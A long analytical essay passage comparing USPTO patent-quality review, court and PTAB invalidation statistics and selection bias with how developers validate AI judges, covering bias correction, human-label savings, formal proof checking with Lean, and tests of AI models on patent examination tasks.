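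The 41 changes had almost no effect on the published rate because reviewers completed roughly 44,000 random reviews in that period. The bigger problem is that hardly anybody checked the compliant findings, which made up more than 80 percent of the total.

A second audit, *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Its Patent Examination Quality Review Program* (Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2025), looked more closely at reviews of continuing applications, which build on an applicant's earlier filing and make up almost a quarter of all applications. Three people check every noncompliant finding, and up to five more checks can follow if the examiner's department disputes it. The USPTO had no written requirement to check compliant findings, and it could provide no evidence that supervisors had checked any in fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

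The unit had a procedure for auditing unusually strict or lenient reviewers, but it couldn't select a lenient one. It flagged reviewers whose noncompliance rate was more than three standard deviations from the average. If the average is 11 percent and the standard deviation is 5 points, the lower limit is minus 4 percent, so even a reviewer who found no errors would not be flagged.

One reviewer found an obviousness error in only 3 of 231 office actions, when the average rate of about 11 percent would have produced around 25. Eight of the 62 reviewers had significantly low rates in at least two of the three years, and the unit audited none of them. A better limit would depend on how many actions each reviewer checked. For 231 actions and an expected rate of 11 percent, three standard deviations of chance variation is about 6 points, so any rate below 5 percent would justify a closer look.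 This reviewer might still be right, because reviewers specialise by technology and some fields may have fewer errors.

In reply to the Inspector General, the office said it already knew that its method was less sensitive to lenient reviewers and that it was testing a new one. It also defended giving compliant findings less attention, arguing that they mean the reviewer and a senior examiner agree. But both may have missed the same prior art. Challengers at the PTAB, who can spend far longer searching, often find documents that the examiner never saw.

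### How 92 percent becomes 84

The office reports compliance with each legal test separately. Its reply to GAO gives these rates for fiscal years 2020 and 2023, and the number of reviewed actions that failed at least one test. That number was 2,708 of 12,012 in 2020 and 1,984 of 12,027 in 2023.

| Legal test | Compliant in 2020 | Compliant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible subject matter | 97.7% | 98.2% |
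| Novelty | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Non-obviousness | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Clear disclosure | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| All four | 77.5% | 83.5% |

The overall pass rate is lower than any of the separate rates because an office action has to pass every test. In 2023 the four failure rates added up to 19.2 percent. The overall pass rate would have been 80.8 percent if no action had failed more than one test, and 92.2 percent if the failures had overlapped as much as possible. The actual rate, which GAO rounds to 84 percent, is near the bottom of that range, so most faulty actions failed only one test.

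GAO recommended a goal for overall compliance. The office agreed to set one, but objected to the claim that an overall goal would describe quality more accurately. It had published a single composite score from 2011 to 2015, and patent applicants had complained that the score didn't show what was affecting quality. The separate rates are more useful for deciding what training examiners need. But a reader who sees four rates above 92 percent may not realise that about one action in six contains an error. The office can easily report the overall rate too, since it already published it in a spreadsheet on its website.

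Even the overall rate omits errors involving double patenting, which is patenting much the same invention twice. According to the Inspector General, reviewers found such errors in 871 of 10,375 office actions on continuing applications. The audit estimates that including them would raise the error rate for these applications from about 17 to 25 percent. The 25 percent figure may be slightly too high, because the audit added the two rates and some actions probably had both kinds of error. The office replied that it publishes double patenting rates in data linked from its annual report.

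The improvement since 2020 is also hard to interpret. The office attributes it to giving examiners about 9 percent more time per application, and studies of individual examiners make this plausible. But the office changed examiners' appraisals in the same period, and it had no comparison group. The reviewers may also have become more lenient, which the office can't rule out because nobody regularly checked their findings of compliance.

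### Errors that reviewers found and nobody fixed

The Inspector General also checked whether supervisors corrected the errors that reviewers found. Auditors randomly sampled 65 of the 2,938 office actions on continuing applications in which reviewers had identified an error. In 23 of the 65, or 35 percent, the examiner's supervisor hadn't corrected it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 26 to 45 percent.

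These 23 actions included 15 unjustified rejections and 10 cases in which the office issued a patent although the reviewer had said that a rejection was missing. Eleven of the 23 actions failed one of the four legal tests, and the examiner's department had agreed with the reviewer in eight of those, so disagreement with the reviewers doesn't seem to be the main explanation. The computer system holds back a patent when a reviewer finds such a failure, but any manager in the department can release it without fixing the problem.

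Some uncorrected errors became irrelevant because the applicant changed or dropped the claim. These errors can still do harm, since an applicant may have given up protection for part of an invention to overcome a mistaken rejection.

In 51 of the 65 cases, auditors found no evidence that supervisors had coached the examiner. This is weaker evidence because, as the office suggested, supervisors may have given advice without recording it. The office accepted all six of the Inspector General's recommendations. It had also accepted all eight of GAO's, but GAO still listed all of them as open in November 2025.

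### What developers compare AI judges with

Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), once AI judges agreed well enough with people on many open-ended tasks, developers adopted them to compare models, provide rewards in training and filter training data. Yet *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers rarely examine the judges' own reliability, and that existing tests focus mainly on agreement with human preferences.

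A reviewer can have a high rate of agreement without being able to tell good work from bad. If 84 percent of office actions are compliant, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 84 percent of the time. Likewise, if a model's answers are right 90 percent of the time, an AI judge that accepts all of them will agree with a perfect human rater on 90 percent of them. Developers need to know separately how often the judge accepts good work and how often it accepts bad work.

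Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how misleading a judge's rate of agreement with the truth can be. If a judge is right in 85 percent of cases, its estimate of a model's accuracy could be up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. It might overrate one model and underrate another by 15 points each, so without further assumptions its ranking is certain to be right only for models more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points. This is a worst case, and a judge whose errors affect all models equally would still rank them correctly, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors are equal.

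Tests with reference answers avoid the mistakes of human raters. They work well for a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. But a judge that does well on ordinary test questions may do worse when an answer has misleading features. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured judges' accuracy on unaltered answers and, separately, their susceptibility to 12 kinds of bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Even strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, were highly susceptible to several of them. A judge's accuracy on unaltered answers can therefore overstate its reliability.

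When human labels are scarce, researchers sometimes use another model as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) evaluated AI judges on 54 collections of code. Human experts scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the measured agreement is therefore agreement with a model, and every judge came from the same model family. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint pointed to the right passage, and no person audited those decisions. Both papers acknowledge these limits, and the second directs readers to the results that didn't depend on the small model.

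If a reference model is weaker than the models being compared, using its answers as the answer key can give the better model a lower score. Suppose the reference model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A loses a point for each of its 5 extra correct answers and scores 95, while Model B loses 15 points and scores 85.

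Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses like this on two-choice questions when the better models correctly answer every question that the reference does. Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly. Llama 3 70B is 79 percent accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and using its answers to grade ten leading models badly scrambled their ranking without fully reversing it. This is a particular danger for superhuman outputs, because a weaker judge may penalise a model where the model has surpassed it.

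### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. The judge's acceptance rate combines the good work it accepts with the bad work it accepts, so:

true share of good work = (acceptance rate − acceptance rate for bad work) ÷ (acceptance rate for good work − acceptance rate for bad work)

If a judge accepts 90 percent of good work, 40 percent of bad work and 70 percent of all work, the true share of good work is (70 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40), or 60 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the uncorrected acceptance rate is reliable at every level of quality only if the judge is perfect. The developer can correct it by estimating how often the judge rejects good work and accepts bad work, which requires a set of outputs with trustworthy labels.

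The set must be larger for a less skilled judge, because the formula divides by the gap between the two acceptance rates. If the developer wrongly estimates that the judge above accepts 45 percent of bad work instead of 40, the estimated share of good work falls only from 60 to 56 percent. For a judge that accepts 75 percent of good work, 65 percent of bad work and 71 percent overall, the same 5-point mistake lowers the estimate from 60 to 20 percent.

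*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that comparing two models is riskier than scoring one, because a correction that works for one model may not work for the other. Suppose 60 percent of each model's outputs are good, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the good ones. It accepts 40 percent of the first model's bad outputs but only 20 percent of the second's, because the second model's mistakes are easier to spot. The raw acceptance rates are 70 and 62 percent. If the developer uses labels from the first model to correct both rates, the estimates become 60 and 44 percent, which widens the gap from 8 points to 16 even though the models are equally good.

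According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most LLM evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough remedies such as combining several prompts or runs. Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove a bias. One experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a fixed number of comparisons to find the best items in a set. When the researchers ignored the judge's bias, choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of the best items they found only from 50 to 51 percent. It helped much more when they also modelled the bias.

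### How much human labelling a judge saves

If developers need human labels anyway, the value of an AI judge depends on how many of those labels it can replace. A common method measures the judge's bias on a small labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's average over a much larger set. For example, if a judge accepts 70 percent of 10,000 outputs, and its acceptance rate on a sample of 200 human-labelled outputs is 10 percentage points higher than the human rate, the corrected estimate is 60 percent.

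Dorner and colleagues prove that this saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at its task. A developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500, however many verdicts the judge provides. In simplified form, with unlimited verdicts from the judge:

effective number of labels = actual number of labels ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 of the right ones, the judge is right 90 percent of the time, the same as the model. But half of its rejections are mistaken, so *ρ*² is only 0.44, and 100 human labels with the judge are as useful as 180 without it. A judge that accepted everything would also be right 90 percent of the time, but *ρ*² would be zero and it would save no human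 labels.

In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the possible savings were often well below half. They exceeded half only when a strong judge assessed a clearly weaker model. Letting the judge express uncertainty, instead of giving a plain yes or no, helped a little. The models tested are now old, but the mathematical limit doesn't depend on the choice of models.

The limit assumes that the judge is no better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible saving rises from half the labels to three-quarters. This could happen where checking is easier than doing the work, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. The result also concerns estimates of a model's average performance, so a judge may still help find particular errors that people can confirm.

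The difficulty with superhuman outputs is the shortage of human labels. Even a method that doubles the usefulness of each label doesn't help when there are no labels, so developers have to measure the judge's error rates on easier work, as they do with shared errors.

### Which of the office's faults recur

The clearest parallel is treating agreement as confirmation. The patent office gives compliant findings less attention because two people agree, and researchers who use one model to validate another reason in much the same way. This is probably riskier with AI judges, because models tend to share errors.

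One-way correction could easily happen with AI judges too. Suppose a judge and a human rater agree on 900 of 1,000 outputs. The developer re-examines the 100 disagreements and decides that the rater was wrong in 40 of them, which raises agreement from 90 to 94 percent. The figure could not have fallen, because nobody re-examined the 900 agreements, where both may have accepted the same bad work. Re-examining a random sample of those agreements or planting known errors among the outputs would give a fairer figure.

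Developers can just as easily make the denominator error, although there is no good evidence of how often they do. If people read 200 of 10,000 accepted outputs and find 10 bad ones, the error rate among the outputs they read is 5 percent, but reporting "10 known errors in 10,000 outputs" would make it look like 0.1 percent.

An AI judge's separate scores for each criterion can mislead in the same way as the patent office's four compliance rates. If outputs pass each of ten criteria 98 percent of the time and the failures are independent, only about 82 percent of outputs will pass all ten.

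Selective sampling is harder to fix for AI judges than for patent examiners. The patent office could require supervisors to choose office actions at random. A developer can also choose outputs at random, but people can label only those they are able to check, which may also be the easiest for the judge. The work being judged also changes as models improve, so a single validation can't show how long a specially trained judge will remain valid. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine this question in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

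Supervisors' freedom to forgive errors is less relevant to AI judges, because it exists partly to help examiners learn and keep up their morale. The failure to act on errors has a closer parallel in AI training. If a developer discovers after training that a judge accepted bad work, the model will already have learned from the reward, and correcting the judge's record won't undo that.

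## What later challenges reveal about accepted work

The patent office's own reviewers have little time for each case and nothing to gain from finding a mistake. But a company sued for infringement can escape the lawsuit by proving that the office should never have granted the patent, and it may spend far more on the search for proof than any examiner could. Courts and the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) therefore test some patents much more rigorously than internal review does. Challengers choose which patents to test, so the results don't apply directly to all the others.

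### How often challenged patents fall

*Our Divided Patent System* (Allison, Lemley and Schwartz, 2015) examined every substantive ruling in American patent lawsuits filed in 2008 and 2009. Courts made 441 final decisions on validity and found the patent invalid in 188 of them (43 percent). A patent that came up in two cases counts twice. The invalidity rate was 26 percent in chemistry, 45 percent in software and 52 percent for mechanical inventions.

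The invalidation rate in biotechnology was 80 percent, but that is only 12 of 15 decisions, and seven of the 12 came from a single case. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA, although the Federal Circuit had upheld some of the same patents. An examiner who granted one of them years earlier may have applied the law of the time correctly, so a court can invalidate a patent even if nobody made a mistake.

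All such percentages depend on the denominator. Many patent owners lose because the court decides that the defendant didn't infringe, and the court may never rule on validity. Allison and colleagues counted 636 disputes with a definite winner, and the patent was held invalid in 188 of them, or only 30 percent.

Since 2012, challengers have also been able to use inter partes review, a PTAB procedure that Congress created to make challenges cheaper and easier (Yelderman 2019). GAO reports that about a third of the patents in PTAB proceedings that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of their claims. IPWatchdog's *Fallacy Dispelled* (2025), an opinion article, puts the share at about half, counting only patents on which a court or the board ruled. The two figures are compatible because many PTAB proceedings end early, when the board declines to hear the challenge or the parties settle.

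An inventors' group asked GAO how the office could report nearly 95 percent compliance with the legal tests when the board overturned so many patents. Challengers don't pick patents at random, which explains much of the gap.

### Why the rate doesn't apply to other patents

Fewer than 1 percent of patents ever face a PTAB challenge, according to GAO. Suppose that challengers attack 10 patents out of 1,000, and that 3 of the 10 fall. If the board is right about all 10, the other 990 could still all be valid, which would make 0.3 percent of the patents invalid. They could also all be invalid, which would make it 99.3 percent. In general:

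lowest possible invalid share = patents that fell ÷ all patents

highest possible invalid share = (patents that fell + patents nobody challenged) ÷ all patents

The gap between the two bounds equals the share of patents that nobody challenged, here 99 percentage points. Ten more rulings would narrow it by only one point. To narrow it much further, researchers have to assume something about how challenged patents differ from the rest. If challenged patents are at least as likely to be invalid as unchallenged ones, the overall share of invalid patents is at most 30 percent. If they are at most as likely to be invalid, the overall share is at least 30 percent. Much of the dispute over patent quality is about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

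The patent office favours the first, and points out that companies often pay for a licence to a strong patent instead of attacking it. *Do Patent Lawsuits Target Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) provides some indirect support. It finds that lenient examiners tend to issue patents that show more signs of weakness and attract more lawsuits, and concludes that owners are substantially more likely to sue over invalid patents than over valid ones. But lenient examiners may also allow broader claims, which cover more products and so give the owner more companies to sue, whether or not the claims are valid.

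The IPWatchdog article goes further, arguing that the rate for decided cases will be around 50 percent however good or bad patents are in general. It relies on George Priest and Benjamin Klein's theory of litigation. When both sides can see that a patent is clearly valid or clearly invalid, they have good reason to settle and save the legal fees. The cases that reach a ruling are the close ones, which go each way about equally often. A patent office that grants mostly excellent patents would then have the same record in court as one that grants mostly terrible patents.

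That goes too far, because if every field's decided cases were close ones that split evenly, courts would hardly have found only 23 of 90 chemistry patents invalid. The two sides also have different amounts at stake. An owner whose patent is found invalid can no longer enforce it against anybody, while the defendant wins only one case, so owners may settle doubtful cases more readily than the theory assumes. But the theory is right that settlement can make the invalidity rate in court differ from the rate among all patents. Allison and colleagues say they don't know the direction of the bias in their data. Perhaps strong cases settle because both sides can predict the result, or perhaps meritless ones settle because paying the owner to go away costs less than a trial.

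### Estimating how many unchallenged patents are invalid

*Why most patents are invalid* (Henkel and Zischka, 2015) tries to estimate what would happen if someone challenged a randomly chosen German patent. Germany suits the question because its Federal Patent Court decides validity separately from infringement. Between 2010 and 2012, the court declared the patent fully invalid in 45 percent of its decisions and partly invalid in another 33 percent.

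Henkel and Zischka interviewed 15 patent attorneys, lawyers and judges, surveyed 320 attorneys and lawyers, and analysed the court's decisions statistically. A talk by Henkel, also titled *Why most patents are invalid*, sets out the argument in two steps:

1. Patents that enter these proceedings are about as robust as the average patent.
2. Fewer than half of the proceedings end in a decision, and those that do involve more robust patents than those that settle.

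If both steps are right, the court's record makes patents look better than they are. For example, 82 of 100 challenged patents might be at least partly invalid. If the parties settle 47 of those 82 cases and 8 of the other 18, the court decides 45 cases and finds 35 of the patents at least partly invalid. Its rate is then 78 percent, while the true rate is 82 percent. The settlement numbers are made up, but 78 percent is the court's actual rate, and 82 percent is Henkel and Zischka's estimate for a random patent. They estimate that 47 percent of patents would be fully invalid. *How many patents are truly valid?* (2019), their journal article, concludes more cautiously that a random patent's risk of invalidity is "in the same range" as that of patents that reached a decision.

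The first step is the weaker one. IPKat's *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016) reports an objection by the patent attorney Aloys Hüttermann, who argues that only about half of the defendants in German infringement cases challenge the patent, and that the others must think it is probably valid. Counting the unchallenged patents as valid raises the share that survives from about 20 percent to about 60 percent. IPKat replies that defendants who believe a patent is invalid may still not challenge it, because they expect to win by showing that they did not infringe it. Hüttermann's correction is therefore probably too large, but some upward correction seems reasonable.

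The other evidence has a similar weakness. Patent lawyers spend their time on patents that somebody cares about, so their impressions of the average patent come from an unusual sample. The statistical analysis can adjust for recorded features such as industry, but it estimates how they relate to invalidity only from patents that reached a decision. The agreement between the interviews, the survey and the analysis is therefore less reassuring than it would be if they relied on separate evidence.

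American studies that correct for selection get much lower figures. Miller (2013), in *Where's the Innovation*, analysed 980 litigated patents with rulings on novelty or obviousness between 2000 and 2010, and estimated that 28 percent of all patents would be found at least partly invalid if litigated. *The Selection Effects (and Lack Thereof) in Patent Litigation* reports that patent owners won fewer than 60 percent of validity decisions. After correcting for selection, it estimates a win rate of 75 percent for the patents that had reached a decision and 85 percent for a matched group, so 15 to 25 percent would be invalid.

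Both American studies use a selection-corrected probit, a model with two linked parts. In simplified form:

a patent reaches a ruling if: recorded features + hidden factors *u* > 0

a patent falls if: recorded features + hidden factors *v* > 0

If *u* and *v* are positively correlated, something missing from the records makes patents both more likely to reach a ruling and more likely to be ruled invalid, so the model lowers its estimate of how likely the other patents were to be invalid. The correlation is hard to estimate because nobody sees how the other patents would have been ruled on. The most convincing way to estimate it is to find something that affects whether a dispute reaches a ruling but is unrelated to the patent's validity. Without that, the answer depends heavily on the assumed statistical distribution of the hidden factors.

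The estimates for patents in general run from 15 percent to 82 percent. Part of the gap comes from differences in law and definitions, since Miller counted only novelty and obviousness, and a partly invalid patent may keep its most important claims. But the German and American corrections also go in opposite directions, and court records can't settle that disagreement because it concerns unchallenged patents. The United States now grants about 365,000 patents a year, so even the lowest estimate implies tens of thousands of invalid ones annually. Bad grants are common by any of these estimates, but the evidence doesn't justify claiming that most patents are invalid.

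### The documents that examiners hadn't seen

Challenges tell us more about how examiners go wrong than about how often. According to GAO, the patent office studied patents that the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) had invalidated and found that the examiner usually hadn't seen the prior art the challenger relied on. It attributed this partly to examiners' unfamiliarity with emerging technologies and their terminology. For example, an examiner who searches for "neural network" will miss an older document that calls the same thing a "connectionist model".

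Henkel and Zischka also found that new prior art was the main reason German courts disagreed with the patent offices, while differences in legal standards mattered much less. Courts were more likely to declare a patent fully invalid when the challenger was a large company, which could presumably pay for a longer search. These findings fit the evidence from examiners' promotions that less time leads to more bad grants.

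Selection affects this evidence too, so missed documents may account for a smaller share of examiners' mistakes overall than of the mistakes that surface at the PTAB. A challenger has good reason to look for a document that the examiner never considered, because it is harder to persuade the board that the examiner read the right document and misunderstood it. Inter partes review also covers only novelty and obviousness, on the basis of patents and printed publications, so it can't reveal that an examiner overlooked an unclear claim.

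In *The Myth of “Bad” Patents*, Metro, Moshiri and Avery (2024) tested whether a longer examination protects a patent in court. Of the 89,248 patent litigation records they started with, only 10,174 (11 percent) had a usable ruling on validity, infringement or enforceability. Patents that had gone through more rejections before the grant were more likely to fail in court, the opposite of what they expected. But patents from tougher examiners, those with lower grant rates, were less likely to fail.

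The two results are compatible because the number of rejections is partly a sign of a weak application, whereas an examiner's general toughness doesn't depend much on any one application. For example, an application in a crowded field gets more rejections because there is more prior art to overcome, and a challenger later has more prior art to search. Similarly, an AI output that went through five rounds of criticism before a judge accepted it may have needed them because it was bad, and it also had five chances to get past the judge, so it would be unwise to assume that the five rounds made it safe.

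Later rulings by courts and the board are better evidence than the original verdict, but they can also be wrong. Marco (2005), in *Learning by Suing*, estimated how often courts err by combining the results of patent cases with the reactions of share prices. If investors are already nearly certain that a patent is valid, a ruling in its favour should barely move the owner's share price, so the size of the movement helps indicate how likely they thought the patent was to be valid. Marco estimated that investors, on average, gave litigated patents a 55 to 70 percent chance of being valid. The approach assumes that investors understand patents reasonably well.

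### When access to the PTAB changes

The share of challenged patents that are invalidated can change even if the patents stay the same. The PTAB can decline to hear a challenge, and in 2025 the patent office began turning away more of them for reasons unrelated to their merits, such as how long the patent had been in force. It also proposed a rule to restrict challenges further. A PTAB rule was a main subject of a Senate hearing in September 2026, judging by the title of McDermott's *Senate IP Subcommittee Focuses on Fee-Setting, PTAB Rule in USPTO Oversight Hearing* (2026).

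Made-up numbers show what such changes can do to the statistics:

| | Before the change | Board turns more challenges away | Companies then file only their best challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents challenged | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Challenges heard | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Patents that fall | 35 | 15 | 21 |
| Share of challenged patents that fall | 35% | 15% | 42% |
| Share of heard challenges that succeed | 50% | 50% | 70% |

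The share of challenged patents that were struck down dropped sharply and then rose to a new high. These swings don't show that examiners' work got better and then worse, because examiners granted all of these patents before the rules changed. Comparing the figure of one third for fiscal year 2023 with a figure from 2026 would be misleading without first working out who could still bring a challenge.

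An AI developer's records can change in the same way. If a company makes it harder for users to report faulty outputs, or stops paying outsiders to find faults, the number of known false acceptances will fall even though the judge hasn't changed.

### Wrong rejections rarely get the same test

A competitor may spend heavily to prove that the patent office should have rejected a patent, but only the applicant has a reason to prove that it should have granted one. Applicants can appeal or file again at their own expense, but many give up. If the invention was unimportant or the company has run out of money, the mistake may go unnoticed. Lemley and Sampat's comparison with European decisions may reveal some of these mistakes, since a few inventions won a patent in Europe but not in the United States. However, it includes only inventions whose owners could afford to apply in both places.

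This gap in the records makes strictness look better than it is. If a new policy blocks 5 bad patents and 15 good ones, later court records will contain 5 fewer invalid patents and nothing about the 15 good ones. An office that granted no patents would have a perfect record. A developer who tunes an AI judge only on accepted outputs that later failed will have the same problem. Every failure is a reason to make the judge stricter, while the good outputs it rejects produce no evidence that it is too strict.

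### What can test an AI judge's verdicts later

No court rules on whether a research summary was correct, but several kinds of later evidence can do part of a court's job.

| Later test | What it can settle | What it leaves open | Which work gets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Whether the statement means what people think it means | Proofs that somebody has formalised |
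| Running code | Whether a program passes its tests | How it behaves in situations the tests don't cover | Potentially every program |
| Replication | Whether a result appears again under similar conditions | Whether the explanation is right | Results that are important or cheap to repeat |
| Resolved forecasts | Whether the predicted event happened | Whether the forecaster reasoned well or was lucky | Short-range questions first |

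Code has a large advantage over patents because a developer can test every program that the judge accepts, although the tests may be poor. Forecasts are more like patents. Suppose an AI judge approves 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, 200 of them resolve within a year, and 20 of those are wrong. The share of wrong predictions among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2 to 82 percent. The failure rate for the rest is probably higher than the observed 10 percent, because next month is usually easier to predict than the next decade. By the time the rest resolve, the developer will probably have replaced the judge and trained other models on its verdicts.

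Most tests of AI judges, including JudgeBench, use problems whose answers the researchers know in advance. Few studies seem to follow a judge's verdicts on new work until a replication or a resolved forecast settles them. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where people have begun to check large amounts of AI-written research.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses AI models to look for mistakes in proofs without a formal proof checker. Its developers ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In every preprint, it found a significant mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

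OpenAI's internal review therefore made 11 false acceptances if every step of a paper must be right, but possibly none if only the main result must be true. The same choice of standard arises with partly invalid patents, and a developer should make it before counting errors. The 11 papers also can't show how OSVerify treats a flawless paper, because they all had flaws. A checker that flagged every paper would have the same perfect score on whether a paper contains a mistake, although the experts' confirmation shows that OSVerify did better than that.

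A second case from the same notes is more worrying. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro fixed. ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times without objecting, but OSVerify found a second error, which broke the proof. Three reviews by closely related systems had missed it, as one would expect if they shared a blind spot. This is only one case, and it comes from an account of OSVerify's successes. OSVerify can also run on OpenAI's models, so its advantage may come from how it searches for errors rather than from using a different model.

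A fairer comparison would use work that experts have judged in full, whether or not anybody suspected a fault. The second batch of First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten research problems, comes close. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that systems from ETH, UCLA, OpenAI and Princeton had 24 hours and no human help, and that two or three referees reviewed each submission. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem in lattice theory, for example, all three referees found the UCLA and OpenAI proofs flawless and all three rejected Princeton's.

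Researchers could give the same submissions to several AI judges and count each judge's false acceptances and false rejections separately. This would avoid the selection problem in patent litigation, because referees examined both strong and weak submissions. But ten problems and four systems produce at most 40 proofs. If 20 are flawed, the estimate of how often a judge accepts a flawed proof will have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The referees could also miss mistakes, particularly in a very long proof.

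### What a proof checker leaves open

A formal proof checker such as Lean won't miss a faulty step as a referee might, but people still have to decide whether it has verified the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove it, so this mistake would come to light, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

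Xena applies the point to 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. In one case, the paper announces a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. Anyone who treated "comes with Lean code" as "verified" would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of these results.

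A sign error also led OpenAI to retract three of the papers without Lean code. Three retractions among some 400 papers is a lower bound on the number of flawed papers, just as the 3 patents invalidated out of 1,000 are a lower bound on the number of invalid patents. The upper bound depends on how many of the other papers somebody has checked carefully.

Checking the statement can be a large job too. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages, and its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of these carefully, and thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that the proof goes through. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) adds that a statement's meaning can change when somebody later updates the definitions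 it relies on. The code may still compile while its users lose track of which mathematical claims it supports.

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the physical theory behind the strong nuclear force, had a problem of this kind. A computer checked the proof, which establishes that a version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee of five experts then examined whether the definitions and the formal statement matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

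The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests. A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who had the idea first. Patent examiners face a similar problem when they search for prior art. An AI judge asked whether a result is both correct and new may be able to use a proof checker to test correctness, but it will have to search earlier work to assess novelty.

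Douglas and colleagues have since released the rest of the material that OpenAI sent them. They marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew about. A developer could similarly label work that an AI judge has accepted but that hasn't been tested since, so that nobody assumes it has passed a later test.

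## AI models that examine patents

Researchers have tested AI models on the patent examiner's job, so we can compare the verdicts of AI judges and human examiners on the same applications. The models did poorly, but they are much weaker than today's best models. Their scores are also hard to interpret because the tests treat the examiner's verdict as the right answer, and examiners are often wrong.

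### Where the models fail

The simplest test is to have a model read an application and predict whether the patent office granted it. The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset has enough data for this, with 4.5 million applications from 2004 to 2018 and the office's final decisions, according to *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (2025). But a wrong prediction doesn't show which part of the examination the model got wrong.

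Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *PANORAMA*, split the job into steps. They collected 8,143 American applications from 2015 to 2024, with each examiner's first rejection, the patents it cited, and the claims before and after the applicant's changes. They then asked 12 models three kinds of question about individual claims:

1. Which of these eight documents did the examiner cite against the claim?
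2. Which of these five paragraphs from a cited document did the examiner rely on?
3. Given the claim and the cited passages, is the claim allowable, not novel, or obvious?

The table shows how often the most accurate model gave exactly the examiner's answer.

| Step | Guessing | Best model | Novelty rejections | Obviousness rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the documents | 0.5% | 51.0% (GPT-4o) | 73.6% | 34.8% |
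| Choose the paragraph | 19.8% | 56.1% (GPT-4o) | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| Give the verdict | 33.5% | 48.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 48.7% | 53.5% |

Models have the most trouble with obviousness in the first step. Obviousness rejections usually combine several documents, and a model that finds only one of them gets no credit in this table. GPT-4o did much worse on obviousness even under a scoring rule that gives partial credit.

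The verdict is the weakest step overall. Examiners had rejected 1,453 of the 2,884 test claims as obvious, so a model that always answered "obvious" would have been right 50.4 percent of the time, more often than Claude. Lim and colleagues therefore prefer a score that gives the three answers equal weight, and on that score Claude beats a model that always gives the same answer. But Claude recognised only 35 percent of the claims that examiners had allowed.

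Several models favoured one answer. A small change in the instructions made GPT-4o much more lenient. It recognised 9 percent of the allowable claims when it answered immediately and 72 percent when it reasoned first, but its overall accuracy fell from 47 to 33 percent because it allowed most claims. The prompt also introduced the documents as the basis for a potential rejection, which may have encouraged models to reject claims.

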